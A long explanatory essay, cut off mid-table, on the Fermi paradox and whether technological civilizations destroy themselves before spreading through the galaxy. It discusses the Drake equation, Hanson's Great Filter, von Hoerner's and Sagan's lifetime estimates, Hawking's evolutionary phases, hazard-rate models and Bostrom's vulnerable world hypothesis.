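# Whether technological civilizations destroy themselves with their own inventions before reaching the stars

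## Why the silence of the sky needs explaining

The Fermi paradox is that technological life could have arisen in many places, but we see no sign of it. The Milky Way contains at least a hundred billion stars, many of them much older than the Sun, and a civilization that began even slightly earlier in the galaxy's history than ours would have had time to spread across it. Yet astronomers have found no alien probe in the Solar System, no confirmed signal and no large engineering work around another star. One family of answers is that technological civilizations do arise but destroy themselves before they spread. Whether such an answer works depends on how strong the puzzle is and on what "destroy" and "the stars" mean.

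### Fermi's question

The name comes from a lunch at the Los Alamos laboratory in the summer of 1950. The physicist Enrico Fermi walked to the dining room with his colleagues Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York. On the way they talked about flying saucers and a *New Yorker* cartoon in which little green men stole the city's trash cans. At the table, after the conversation had moved to something else, Fermi asked where everybody was, and the others laughed because they understood at once that he meant extraterrestrials.

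Fermi never published on the subject. What we know comes from letters that Eric Jones, a Los Alamos scientist, collected from the three surviving witnesses in 1984. Jones reports in *Where Is Everybody?* that they remembered the wording slightly differently, and that the date of the cartoon (20 May 1950) settled the year. York alone recalled that Fermi then estimated the chances of earthlike planets, of life, of humans and of lasting high technology, and concluded that visitors should have come long ago and many times over. York also thought that Fermi offered reasons for their absence: interstellar flight might be impossible, or never worth the effort, or technological civilization might not last long enough. The last of these is the self-destruction answer in outline. But York warned Jones that his memory of these remarks was hazy and that Jones should probably discount them.

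Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, objected to both halves of the name. He argued that Fermi doubted interstellar travel, not the existence of aliens. The inference from "they are not here" to "they do not exist" came from the astrophysicist Michael Hart in 1975 and the physicist Frank Tipler in 1980, and the phrase "Fermi paradox" did not appear in print until 1977. Gray's account of Fermi's views relies on the part of York's letter that York told Jones to discount. His logical point is stronger. The argument produces no strict contradiction, because it assumes that interstellar travel is feasible, that settlers would fill the galaxy quickly, that Earth would be among their worlds and that the settled state would last. *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem* (2016), a reply to Gray, concedes little about the name and maintains that the problem is still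 the central one for SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.

### Old stars and short crossings

The question gets its force from a comparison of two lengths of time. Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, started from the observation that no intelligent beings from outer space are on Earth now, which he called Fact A. He then imagined a civilization that sends ships at a tenth of the speed of light to the hundred nearest stars, all within about 20 light-years, and whose colonies later do the same. Without pauses, the frontier would pass through most of the galaxy in 650,000 years. Pauses about as long as the voyages would roughly double that time.

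The galaxy is about 10 billion years old. If nobody has arrived simply because nobody has had time, then the first starfaring species appeared no more than two million years before humanity, a gap of about 1/5,000 of the galaxy's age. Hart considered this possible but highly unlikely.

Later models slow the frontier down, but most still don't support the explanation that civilizations haven't had time to reach us. Jones simulated a migration driven by population growth and found that the frontier advanced at 6% of the ships' speed. At Hart's ship speed, crossing a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide would take about 17 million years. *Exploring Fermi's Paradox using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (2024) includes the time needed to colonize each world and estimates about 26 million years. At that rate, five billion years would allow 192 successive crossings.

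Even with very slow ships, a civilization would have had time to spread across the galaxy. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2019) takes into account that stars drift past one another and carry any settlements with them. Because the fastest stars move at about 100 kilometres per second, the crossing would take at most about 300 million years, or 3% of the galaxy's age, whatever the speed or range of the ships.

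In a dissenting estimate from 1981, William Newman and Carl Sagan argued that a long-lived civilization must have low population growth, and that settling the galaxy at such a pace could take as long as the galaxy has existed, or longer. Their result assumes that population pressure drives emigration, which is doubtful because leaving for other stars would hardly relieve crowding at home. *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox* (2013) gives a fair summary of the modelling, in which most calculated times are much shorter than the age of the galaxy and a few are much longer.

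A short crossing time does not guarantee a visit. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues also found conditions under which settlements die out about as fast as new ones begin, so Earth could remain unvisited for long periods in an inhabited galaxy. Still, the absence of visitors is harder to explain than the absence of signals, because the search for signals has barely begun. By Gray's count, radio surveys had covered only 0.3 gigahertz of the 1-to-10-gigahertz microwave window across much of the sky and 2 gigahertz for 800 stars, and most observed each position for only minutes. The G-HAT survey, which Centauri Dreams' *SETI* (2015) describes, instead used infrared data from a NASA satellite to search 100,000 galaxies for waste heat from galaxy-scale engineering.

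### The Drake equation

How many civilizations should there be to find? The astronomer Frank Drake, who had carried out a pioneering radio search in 1960, wrote down a formula for this number as the agenda of a small meeting at Green Bank, West Virginia, in November 1961:

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

N is the number of civilizations in the Milky Way whose emissions we could detect. The other terms are as follows.

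| Factor | Meaning | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| R | Stars suitable for intelligent life that form each year | Measured, and fairly well known in 1961 |
| fp | Fraction of those stars with planets | Measured since the 1990s; a large fraction |
| ne | Planets per system with conditions suitable for life | Partly measured |
| fl | Fraction of suitable planets on which life appears | Guess |
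| fi | Fraction of life-bearing planets on which intelligence emerges | Guess |
| fc | Fraction of civilizations that develop detectable technology | Guess |
| L | Average number of years for which they stay detectable | Guess |

The Drake equation estimates N, the number of detectable civilizations, much as one might estimate how many students attend a university, by multiplying the number who enter each year by the number of years they stay. The first six factors give the number of new detectable civilizations per year, and L is their longevity. According to the SETI Institute's page *Drake Equation*, the Green Bank group guessed that about one new civilization appears each year, which would make N equal to L. Drake's own figure of 10,000 civilizations assumes an average lifetime of 10,000 years, while other estimates run from one to several million. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg,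 Drexler and Ord (2018) object that such calculations treat highly uncertain factors as if they were known, and that intelligent life may simply be rare.

Self-destruction affects the Drake equation through longevity, the length of time a civilization remains detectable. Drake considered this factor the most uncertain, and it cannot be derived from astronomy or biology. Humanity has been detectable for about 100 years so far, which sets a minimum, and some pessimists expect little more than that.

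An average can also mislead. In *Reflections on the Equation*, Drake described asking lecture audiences to write down their own estimates of L. Suppose that 90 people out of 100 write 100 years, nine write 2,000 years and one writes a billion. The mean is about ten million years, almost all of it due to a single answer. Likewise, if 99 in 100 civilizations destroyed themselves within a few centuries or millennia and the last survived for a billion years, the galaxy would still contain a great many detectable civilizations at any time. A high rate of self-destruction is therefore not enough to explain the silence.

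### Hanson's Great Filter

Drake's formula has no term for settlement: each civilization stays where it began. The economist Robin Hanson put expansion at the centre. Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, listed the steps by which lifeless matter might lead to a civilization that spreads visibly through space, and noted that the list was not complete:

1. The right star system, including organic material
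2. Something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. Simple single-cell life
4. More complex single cells
5. Sexual reproduction
6. Organisms made of many cells
7. Large-brained animals that use tools
8. Where humanity is now
9. A colonization explosion

Hanson used the term "colonization explosion" for an expansion that moves outward at nearly the speed of light, uses most of the resources it reaches and is too dispersed for any single disaster to stop.

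At least one step must be improbable because the sequence could have started in so many places. Hanson put the number of stars in our observable past at a billion trillion, or 10²¹. The chance that a given star leads to a colonization explosion is the product of the chances of all the steps. If that product were well above one in 10²¹, we should expect to see at least one explosion somewhere (with some allowance for the time that light and colonists need to get here). We see none, so something, called the Great Filter, must make the product tiny. A product of a few factors can be tiny only if at least one of them is small.

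The improbability could be spread over several steps. In a fuller count, Hanson identified roughly eleven difficult steps and observed that an average chance of one in a hundred at each would be enough to explain the silence. Eleven such chances multiply to one in 10²².

The inference assumes that some members of an advanced civilization would expand if they could, and that we would notice. Hanson based the first assumption on life on Earth, where a few individuals can open a new niche even if all the others stay where they are. For the second, he argued that colonists would rearrange what they found. Solar collectors built from a star's asteroids, for example, could visibly alter its light. Neither assumption is certain. Hanson acknowledged that if interstellar travel is much harder than it looks, the silence needs less explanation and the filter is correspondingly smaller.

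An early filter is an improbable step that humanity has already passed, such as the origin of single-cell life. A late filter lies between our present stage and the colonization explosion. We cannot tell from the silence alone whether the filter is early or late. Hanson suspected that most of it lies in the biological past, in the steps that science understands least. A late filter does not have to be self-destruction, since a permanent ban on colonization would also leave the sky silent.

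### What counts as reaching the stars

"Reaching the stars" can refer to achievements of very different difficulty. The easiest is a self-sufficient settlement on another world, perhaps one as near as Mars. Nobody in another star system would notice it, but it would let a civilization survive the ruin of one planet. Hanson thought that a war devastating enough to act as a filter would probably have to come before a species had spread across its own planetary system, unless the war could destroy its sun. The period in which a species can wipe itself out at one stroke therefore ends, roughly, when its settlements can survive without the home planet. The sooner civilizations can reach that point, the more dangerous each year before it must be for self-destruction to stop them all.

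A probe sent to another star gives its builders no refuge, and a handful of probes would barely be noticeable across the galaxy. *A Computational Analysis of Galactic Exploration with Space Probes* (2009) cites a simulation in which eight probes needed about 292 million years to explore 4% of the galaxy. Self-replicating probes, which build copies of themselves from local material and send them to other stars, would explore far more in that time. Tipler estimated that such machines could explore or colonize the whole galaxy in less than 300 million years with the rockets of his day.

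The last stage on Hanson's list is spreading through the galaxy, and it is the only stage the silence is direct evidence about. Starting from one inhabited system, only 36 doublings would produce about 100 billion. A galaxy in which many species had settled a neighbouring planet, or sent out a few probes, would look much like the one we observe. The silence therefore supports, at most, the claim that civilizations stop short of expanding widely. The claim that they all fall before founding even one independent settlement is much stronger and needs separate evidence.

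### Collapse, extinction and falling silent

Global collapse is a worldwide, large and lasting loss of population, institutions and technical ability, from which survivors may or may not rebuild. Centauri Dreams' *The 'Great Filter' Tackles Fermi* (2008), which discusses an article by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, uses Rome to show why rebuilding matters. The Goths took the city in 410, and Europe gradually rebuilt, reaching the Renaissance about a thousand years later. That is a long time for the people who live through it but a short one for a civilization that might last for millions of years. Such a collapse postpones expansion. To prevent expansion, a collapse would have to be so severe that, as Hanson put it, "nothing was left to rise from the ashes and try again."

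Extinction, the death of every member of a species, is more severe than collapse because it rules out recovery. A permanent collapse could keep the sky just as quiet while leaving millions of people alive. The Drake equation does not distinguish between permanent and temporary collapse because, as Hanson noted, it treats a civilization that has disappeared as gone for good.

A civilization can also become undetectable without suffering any harm. Drake observed that ours is already becoming harder to detect, as cable television, direct-to-home satellite broadcasts and mobile phones replace older transmitters that sent far more energy into space. L measures how long a civilization remains detectable, so a society that stopped wasting power on its broadcasts would shorten L just as a nuclear war would.

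## The argument step by step, and where it came from

Writers on alien life first used self-destruction to estimate L, the longevity factor in the Drake equation, and only later to explain why nobody has reached Earth. The change matters because a few survivors are compatible with an estimate of how many civilizations exist, but are much harder to reconcile with the absence of visitors.

### Von Hoerner's two drives

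The German astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner published an early quantitative version of the argument in *Science* in 1961, the year of the Green Bank meeting. He held that two drives, the struggle for domination and the wish for an easy life, had produced much of the scientific and technological progress on Earth. He argued that, unchecked, the first leads to complete destruction and the second to biological or mental degeneration. Time's *Advice from Space* reported that von Hoerner thought suitable planets might be fairly common and that some of their inhabitants could send radio messages between the stars. He thought civilizations were scarce because they were short-lived.

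He distinguished four endings and gave each a probability and a typical lifetime:

| Ending | Probability | Typical lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction of all life on the planet | 5% | 100 years |
| Destruction of higher life only | 60% | 30 years |
| Physical or mental degeneration | 15% | 30,000 years |
| Loss of interest in science and technology | 20% | 10,000 years |

Von Hoerner gave no weight to a civilization that lasts indefinitely. The weighted average lifetime is about 6,500 years. Violent endings make up 65% of the cases but contribute only 23 years to that average, and nearly all the rest comes from civilizations that fade after thousands of years. The probabilities were his own judgement, and he soon used other numbers. In *Astronomical Aspects of Interstellar Communication* (1973), he assumed a lifetime of 100,000 years, which he called a free guess, and arrived at 40,000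 technological civilizations in the galaxy.

By then he was more interested in why civilizations would run into trouble. In *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion*, von Hoerner (1975) described three crises that he expected every civilization to face: overpopulation, self-destruction and, some thousands of years later, genetic degeneration, because medicine weakens natural selection while harmful mutations continue. He reasoned that any species that comes to dominate its planet must have inherited a strong urge to fight for supremacy. The way cooperation had developed made matters worse, because families had merged into tribes, and tribes into nations, by uniting against a common enemy, and a whole planet has no outside enemy.

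His estimate of the risk of war is simple enough to check. Weapon systems become obsolete about every seven years, and each replacement can upset the balance of deterrence. If q is the chance of a major nuclear war in each seven-year cycle, the chance of war within t years is

Q = 1 − (1 − q)^(t/7)

If q, the risk of war per cycle, is 10%, war becomes more likely than peace after 46 years. At 5%, this takes about 95 years. More than half a century has passed without a nuclear war since von Hoerner published the calculation. At a risk of 10% per cycle, the chance of a peace that long would have been about 45%, so it is hardly evidence against that figure. It is evidence against 30%, the highest value he considered, at which the chance would have been about 7%.

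The population forecast has proved less accurate. Von Hoerner noticed that the growth rate had risen in proportion to the number of people, and a curve of that kind reaches infinity at a definite date, which he calculated as 2026. He knew the population would not become infinite, and predicted a drastic change within a few decades, through either great effort or deep suffering. He thought that controlling population would require government regimentation. In 2026 the world has a little over eight billion people, and the population is growing by less than 1% a year, compared with 2% in 1972. Birth rates fell in most countries, in many without compulsion.

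The Soviet critic Kaplan (1971) wrote in *Extraterrestrial Civilizations*, the English edition of a 1969 Russian book, that extrapolation inevitably produces "explosions" of population, energy or information, and that none of them would actually occur. He thought a forecast could cover at most about as many years as the data behind it. This warning applies to every version of the self-destruction argument, since each extends a few centuries of one planet's history to other worlds. Kaplan himself expected civilizations to develop without limit, but he inferred this from an abstract definition of a civilization and had no more data than von Hoerner.

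Von Hoerner also did not believe that self-destruction alone could explain the silence. A species gets another chance after a small failure, and after a severe one, another species on the planet may get a chance much later. These delays are probably short on astronomical timescales, so civilizations that have mastered every crisis would eventually occupy all the habitable planets. He called this "a process of repeated filtering", two decades before Hanson's Great Filter. He needed a further crisis to explain why we see no activity from these survivors. The safest way to survive is to stop changing, so they might regulate themselves into permanent stagnation.

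He had doubts about that as well. In *von Hoerner on SETI*, a 1979 interview with Gearhart, he said that civilizations might have to stagnate to survive, but he could not see why this should hold "without an exception or two in a billion of cases". He estimated that the galaxy had a billion habitable planets. One exception would be enough, because its descendants could move from star to star as the Polynesians moved from island to island.

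### Ruin within a century or survival for billions of years

The best-known alternative to von Hoerner's short lifetimes is the claim that civilizations have only two likely futures. A technological civilization either destroys itself within about a century of becoming able to communicate between the stars, or it masters its self-destructive tendencies and survives for billions of years. The Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovskii and Carl Sagan gave this claim its familiar form in their book *Intelligent Life in the Universe* (1966).

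Sagan (1963), in *Direct Contact Among Galactic Civilizations by Relativistic Interstellar Spaceflight*, estimated that a new technical civilization appears in the galaxy every ten years, so the number of civilizations, N, is a tenth of their average lifetime in years, L. If every civilization destroyed itself within 100 years, the galaxy would contain fewer than ten at any time. If all lasted more than 100 million years, it would contain more than ten million. Sagan found von Hoerner's estimates very pessimistic and thought it more reasonable that at least a few per cent survive, which raises the average lifetime to about ten million years and N to about a million. Sagan later gave a range of 50,000 to one million civilizations substantially ahead of ours and described Shklovskii and himself as cautious optimists, in a passage quoted on Babelio, a website for readers.

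The two-outcome claim requires a civilization's hazard rate, the yearly probability of catastrophe, to fall close to zero and stay there once it gets through its first dangerous century. In support, Sagan argued that a stable society would select its own members so that genetic change could not undermine it, and that its technology could cope with geological upheaval and perhaps even with the ageing of its star. On the danger that matters most here, a society's own weapons, he said only that a civilization which has learned to live with itself is unlikely to destroy itself afterwards.

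Even if we accept the claim, it does not explain the silence. Sagan then supposed that each of the million civilizations launches one starship a year, and concluded that one of them had probably visited Earth at least once in historical times. Nobody has found good evidence of such a visit. As in Drake's example of the lecture audience, a few very long-lived civilizations are enough to raise Fermi's question again. Self-destruction can explain the silence only if long survival is almost impossible.

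By the end of the 1970s, writers were stating the argument in that stronger form. T. A. Heppenheimer's *Toward Distant Suns* (1979), which the National Space Society has put online, lists among a few reasonable solutions to the paradox that civilizations destroy themselves before they gain a foothold in the galaxy. Heppenheimer took this to imply that intelligence does not help a species live long.

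### Hawking's three phases

The physicist Stephen Hawking placed the same worry in the history of evolution. In his public lecture *Life in the Universe* (1996), he divided that history into three phases according to how living things store and change information.

The Darwinian phase lasted about three and a half billion years. Organisms passed on information in their DNA, which changed slowly through random mutation and natural selection. In the external transmission phase, roughly the last ten thousand years, people have handed down knowledge through language, especially writing, while their DNA has hardly changed. In the self-design phase, which Hawking thought was just beginning, people will rewrite their own DNA or build machines that copy and redesign themselves.

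Hawking's case rests mainly on the difference in speed between the first two phases. He estimated that the useful information in human DNA has changed by about one bit a year since our ancestors separated from the apes. New books in English add about a hundred billion bits a year. He called most of that garbage, but useful knowledge still accumulates at least millions of times faster than useful genes do. Our instincts change at the slower, genetic rate. Aggression helped our ancestors survive, since those who killed or subdued other men took their women and food, but with modern weapons it could destroy the species. Hawking considered nuclear war the most immediate danger, and also named a genetically engineered virus and an unstable greenhouse effect. He said there was no time to wait for natural selection to make people wiser and kinder.

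This shows that instincts change more slowly than technology, but not that the control of technology must also lag. People control nuclear weapons and viruses with laws, treaties, inspections and safety procedures, not just instinct, and these also belong to external transmission. A society can rewrite a law in a year. Whether it does so in time depends on its institutions, and we can't determine that from Hawking's comparison of bits in genes and books.

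According to popular summaries of the lecture, civilization becomes unstable in the external transmission phase. Hawking raised this possibility when he listed reasons why no aliens have visited us. He supposed that intelligent beings evolve as far as that phase and that "at that point, the system becomes unstable". But earlier in the lecture he had given a similar warning about the phase in which life designs itself, saying that "it may be unstable, and life may destroy itself". The popular summaries leave out this earlier warning.

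The two passages describe different dangers. In the external transmission phase, the danger is that people have new weapons but still have their old aggressive instincts. Self-design could remove that danger by reducing aggression, and Hawking expected a race that managed this to spread to other stars. But self-design has its own risks. He predicted that some people would break the laws against human genetic engineering, and that unimproved humans would be unable to compete with improved ones and would die out or become unimportant. He did not explain how a self-designing race might then destroy itself.

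Popular accounts also add details that Hawking did not mention. They name weaponised general AI and antimatter as the inventions that escape control, and they describe global governance weakening until society collapses. Hawking called self-destruction a very pessimistic answer, hoped it was untrue and preferred the idea that other intelligent beings exist and have overlooked us.

### Inherited behaviour

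In 2024 the Estonian palaeontologist Olev Vinn turned the point about instincts into a separate hypothesis. Natural selection shapes a species' behaviour long before the species has technology. Some of these inherited patterns of behaviour may be incompatible with a technological civilization, and if intelligent species generally have such patterns, most civilizations will not last long.

The main weakness is that the evidence comes from one species. Humans inherit aggression, but they also inherit a capacity to cooperate with strangers, care for their children and learn rules, and we can't infer from humans which tendency prevails on other worlds. Von Hoerner's claim that a dominant species must have a strong urge to fight would justify extending the argument to other worlds if it were true. But a species could also come to dominate its planet because its members cooperate in unusually large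 groups.

The difficulty is worse if inherited aggression differs from species to species, because self-destruction would then remove the most violent and leave the galaxy to the others. In his interview with Gearhart, von Hoerner expected that badly aggressive civilizations would kill themselves off and that the survivors would be gentler and more reasonable. Vinn's hypothesis can account for the silence only if evolution almost never produces intelligence without fatal instincts, and the single example of humanity cannot establish that.

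### The appeal to entropy

Some versions of the argument draw on thermodynamics. They start from Hawking's description of a living thing as an ordered system that resists disorder and reproduces. In these versions, a civilization is also an ordered system, so when its inventions outgrow its ability to manage them, disorder increases until society breaks down. Hawking did not draw this conclusion himself, and used the second law of thermodynamics to explain how living things stay ordered.

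The law states that the total entropy of an isolated system, one that exchanges neither energy nor matter with its surroundings, never decreases. Earth is not such a system. When a system exchanges energy with its surroundings, its entropy changes in two ways:

ΔS = ΔS(exchange) + ΔS(internal), where ΔS(internal) ≥ 0

Processes inside the system can only add entropy, but exchange with its surroundings can carry entropy away, and if it carries away enough, the system becomes more ordered. Sunlight comes from a surface at about 5,800 kelvin. Earth sends nearly the same amount of energy back into space as infrared radiation, at an average of about 255 kelvin. Since the entropy of radiation is roughly proportional to its energy divided by its temperature, Earth gets rid of about twenty times as much entropy as it receives. By von Hoerner's 1975 figures, sunlight also delivers about 26,000 times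 the power that humanity then used.

Social disorder is not a form of entropy in any case. Shuffling all five million books in a national library would leave readers unable to find anything, but it would add only about 10⁻¹⁵ joules per kelvin of entropy, despite the enormous number of possible arrangements. Warming one gram of water by one degree adds more than ten trillion times as much. A well-governed city and a city in civil war may differ very little in thermodynamic entropy, and the second law does not make either more likely.

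Life on Earth has stayed ordered for about three and a half billion years under the same law, so the law cannot by itself imply that a civilization will fail within a few centuries. Hawking cited the physicist Freeman Dyson's result that life could in principle adapt to an ever-smaller supply of ordered energy and continue forever.

Complicated arrangements need constant upkeep, and there are usually many more ways for them to fail than to work. A society that loses its energy supply, or the people who know how to repair things, will decay. Collapse is therefore possible, but we can't tell from this how likely it is, because societies also repair themselves. Energy use also has a physical limit, because all the energy a civilization uses ends up as heat. Von Hoerner calculated that human energy use could grow only 317-fold before the heat warmed Earth by one degree Celsius. At the 7% annual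 growth of Western consumption at the time, that would have taken 82 years, but energy use has grown much more slowly since then. The limit constrains growth on a single planet, but a civilization can stay within it without collapsing.

### The five premises

Without the thermodynamics, the argument rests on five premises. Each is a claim about the world that evidence could refute.

1. **The power to destroy grows as technology advances.** Von Hoerner put the world's nuclear arsenal in the early 1970s at ten tons of TNT for every living person, a power that did not exist a generation earlier. The premise would be false if destructive power reached a ceiling, or if defences improved so quickly that the greatest damage anyone could do stopped rising.

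2. **The ability to manage this power grows more slowly.** Scholars of regulation call the lag of laws and institutions behind technology the pacing problem. A record in which societies usually brought dangerous technologies under control before they did irreversible harm would refute the premise for humanity. Sagan imagined an exception elsewhere: worlds that settle their national conflicts and form planetary governments before anyone builds weapons of mass destruction.

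3. **Misuse of the new power weakens governance, and with it the control of every other danger.** A war fought with new weapons, for example, might end the cooperation that keeps epidemics in check. The premise would fail if disasters and near misses generally led governments to build stronger institutions.

4. **A lasting global collapse comes before the settlement of other stars.** A civilization that founded a self-sufficient settlement beyond its home planet first, or that regularly recovered from its collapses, would contradict this. The astronomer Michael Garrett has proposed a version in which AI arrives too early for settlement to succeed.

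5. **The first four premises hold for nearly all civilizations.** The discovery of one widely settled civilization would refute this directly. Good reasons to expect civilizations to differ greatly in their politics, biology or history would undermine it.

The first two premises describe a growing gap between power and control, but the gap does no damage until somebody misuses the power. The third premise, that one failure leads to others, has the least support in the older literature. Von Hoerner did suggest that overcrowding makes war more likely, but he mostly treated his crises separately, and Hawking just listed war, viruses and climate. The argument needs the third premise for every danger that damages a civilization without destroying it, but not for an invention that kills everyone at once.

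The conclusion requires every premise to hold, so moderate confidence in each leaves much less confidence in the whole argument. If each of the first four premises applies to 90% of the civilizations that met the earlier ones, then 66% of civilizations collapse before they reach the stars. About a third escape, and that would still be enough to fill the galaxy.

The argument therefore depends most on the fifth premise, which is also the hardest to support with evidence from Earth. Hanson expected great diversity even among civilizations that expand, because nothing travels faster than light to keep distant societies alike. Civilizations that have never been in contact have even less reason to resemble one another. Some might have a single government from the start, easier access to a neighbouring planet or a slower path to powerful weapons, yet the argument requires almost all of them to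 fail.

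## When the power to destroy grows faster than the power to prevent

The hazard rate combines the argument's first two premises, on destructive power and on control, in a single number. It is the probability per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet, and it has two parts:

hazard rate = (dangerous events per year) × (fraction that the defences fail to stop)

A dangerous event here is any attack or accident that would be catastrophic if nothing stopped it. Suppose such events become twice as frequent every 20 years, while better defences halve the fraction that gets through over the same period. The hazard rate then stays constant, even though the inventions have become far more dangerous. Destructive power outpaces control only if the frequency of dangerous events grows by a larger factor than defences cut the fraction that gets through.

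### Three civilizations with the same starting risk

If h(t) is the hazard rate at time t, the probability that a civilization survives for T years is

S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt)

The integral adds up the hazard over the whole period. For example, three civilizations could all start with a hazard of 0.1% a year.

| Path of the hazard rate | Accumulated hazard | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1% a year | 1 after 1,000 years | 37% |
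| Doubles every 50 years | 4.5 after 300 years | 1% |
| Halves every 50 years | Never more than 0.072 | 93%, for ever |

In the second civilization, the yearly risk reaches 6.4% by year 300, and about three-quarters of the accumulated risk comes from the final 100 years. In the third, the yearly risk shrinks so fast that the total stays small even over infinite time.

Whether the hazard rises or falls over time matters more than its starting level. If the third civilization's hazard started ten times higher, at 1% a year, and still halved every 50 years, the civilization would have a 49% chance of lasting forever. The second civilization's chance of survival would still fall to 1% if its hazard started ten times lower, at 0.01% a year, and doubled every 50 years. That would take about 465 years, only 165 years longer than with its original starting hazard.

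A civilization can last for ever only if its annual risk of destroying itself keeps falling towards zero. If the risk levelled off at one in 100,000 a year, only about one civilization in 22,000 would survive the next million years. For Sagan's long-lived civilizations, it would have to level off far lower. Von Hoerner's calculation uses a constant risk of war of 10% per seven-year weapons cycle, or about 1.5% a year.

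To explain the silence, the hazard would have to be high enough to stop nearly every civilization before it spreads. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) gives an upper bound of about 5,000 years for the typical lifespan if life and intelligence arise readily, which is an optimistic assumption, and if no more than one civilization exists in the galaxy at a time. A constant hazard of 0.02% a year would produce that average, but the average doesn't tell us how many civilizations last long enough to spread. Suppose a civilization needs 500 years to found settlements that can survive without the home planet. At a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, 61% would succeed. For only one in a million to succeed, the constant hazard would have to be about 2.8% a year. A hazard that started at 0.1% a year and doubled every 50 years would stop practically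 all of them, but only if the doubling continued on every inhabited world.

### More people with the power to destroy

One thing that could make the hazard rise in this way is wider access. Suppose that E people, or groups, are each able to cause a global catastrophe, and that each has a probability p of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of them does it is

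1 − (1 − p)^E

With a million such actors and a p of one in 100 million, the risk is about 1% a year. With ten million actors it is 9.5%, and with 100 million it is 63%, even though nobody has become more malicious. *Existential Risk and the Fermi Paradox*, a 2022 post on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, argues informally that attack improves faster than defence until a small group can destroy the species, and that "if they can, sooner or later they will."

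Biotechnology is the usual example, because a pathogen copies itself and its maker needs no army or missile. In *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013), the mathematician Joshua Cooper used it to answer the Fermi paradox. He argued that every species that reaches space will almost immediately work out its own genetic chemistry with the computers that it used to design its rockets. Some individual will then use that knowledge to design a pathogen that kills everyone. On this argument, no civilization could acquire the rockets it needs to escape and stay ignorant of genetics. Cooper also discussed how humanity might prevent such an attack, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that every species destroys itself.

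Sotos (2019), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, models this idea with two parameters, one for how lethal a civilization's biotechnology is to its population and one for the civilization's psychology and society. The civilization's longevity, L, must be less than one divided by the product of the two. The example above works the same way. A million actors, each with a one in 100 million chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, produce 0.01 catastrophes a year, or an average wait of 100 years.

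Sotos used data from PubMed, a database of biomedical publications, to inform the biotechnology parameter. The model gives human civilization a median survival time of decades to centuries, even with optimistic values for the social parameter. In the model, only one civilization in 10²⁴ would be left after 80 times the median. If every civilization develops advanced biotechnology before it starts to settle other stars in earnest, that rate of loss is enough to account for Hanson's Great Filter.

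Publication data can indicate how many people work in a field, but not how many of them could end a civilization. The social parameter is even harder to estimate, because nobody has ever done it. The figure of one in 10²⁴ also depends on the strong assumption that each civilization faces the same hazard for 80 median lifetimes, with its chance of survival halving in each one.

If hazard rates instead vary between civilizations and follow an exponential distribution with average h, the fraction that survives for T years is 1/(1 + hT). An average hazard of 0.69% a year would give identical civilizations a median lifetime of a century. After 8,000 years, only one in 10²⁴ of them would survive, compared with one in 56 if their hazard rates varied. The safest civilizations outlast the rest and eventually make up nearly all the survivors.

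### Independent actors and fixed defences

The formula for E actors assumes that they decide independently, but real attackers share ideologies, training and targets. If a weapon takes a team of 1,000 to build, and each team is as unlikely to act as one person was before, then a million people amount to 1,000 independent actors, and the yearly risk falls from 1% to 0.001%. Large teams also have members who may lose their nerve or inform the police.

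Imitation may instead raise p after the first attack, because one attack can inspire others. This matters most for weapons that destroy one city at a time, since nobody would survive to imitate an attack that killed everyone. The value of p may also change as more people gain access to a technology. The first people to master it are usually specialists whose employers know them, while later users may include anyone who can follow instructions.

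Defences also change. If the number of capable people rises tenfold, the risk stays about the same as long as new defences stop nine in ten of the attempts that would previously have succeeded. A reader of Schneier's post replied that many people are working hard on such defences and get no attention when they succeed, like the programmers who fixed the Y2K date problem in time.

*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) argues that technical progress and social cooperation tend to develop together, because societies that cooperate badly do not last. Societies should therefore cooperate enough to deal with any danger they can recognize and reduce. On this view, nuclear war, carbon dioxide pollution and unsustainable growth can't explain much of the Fermi paradox. Only an unforeseen danger could, and it would have to be very likely and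 fatal to advanced AI systems as well as to living things.

This is a good reason to doubt a model in which defences never improve, but it doesn't show that they improve soon enough. Selection among societies works when some fail and others survive, but a planet with one global civilization has no others to replace it. People can also agree that a danger is serious and still fail to reduce it if each would rather someone else paid.

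### Bostrom's urn of inventions

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has drawn many balls but no black one so far. Bostrom credits this to luck rather than wise policy, and adds that we have no way to un-invent a technology.

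His main example is an alternative history in which an atomic bomb could be made from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. In the alternative history, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could have tried to keep the discovery secret, but other people would have made the same discovery. Governments could have banned glass, but fragments would have remained everywhere. Even if attacks with these bombs had ruined civilization, survivors who remembered the method could have used it again as soon as they relearned how to make glass and generate electricity.

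The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that the urn contains at least one black ball. In Bostrom's more exact wording, continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines this condition by three features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
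- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve problems that require states to cooperate, especially when their vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states pursue their own interests, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

He then distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

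| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual can devastate civilization | Nuclear bombs made from common materials |
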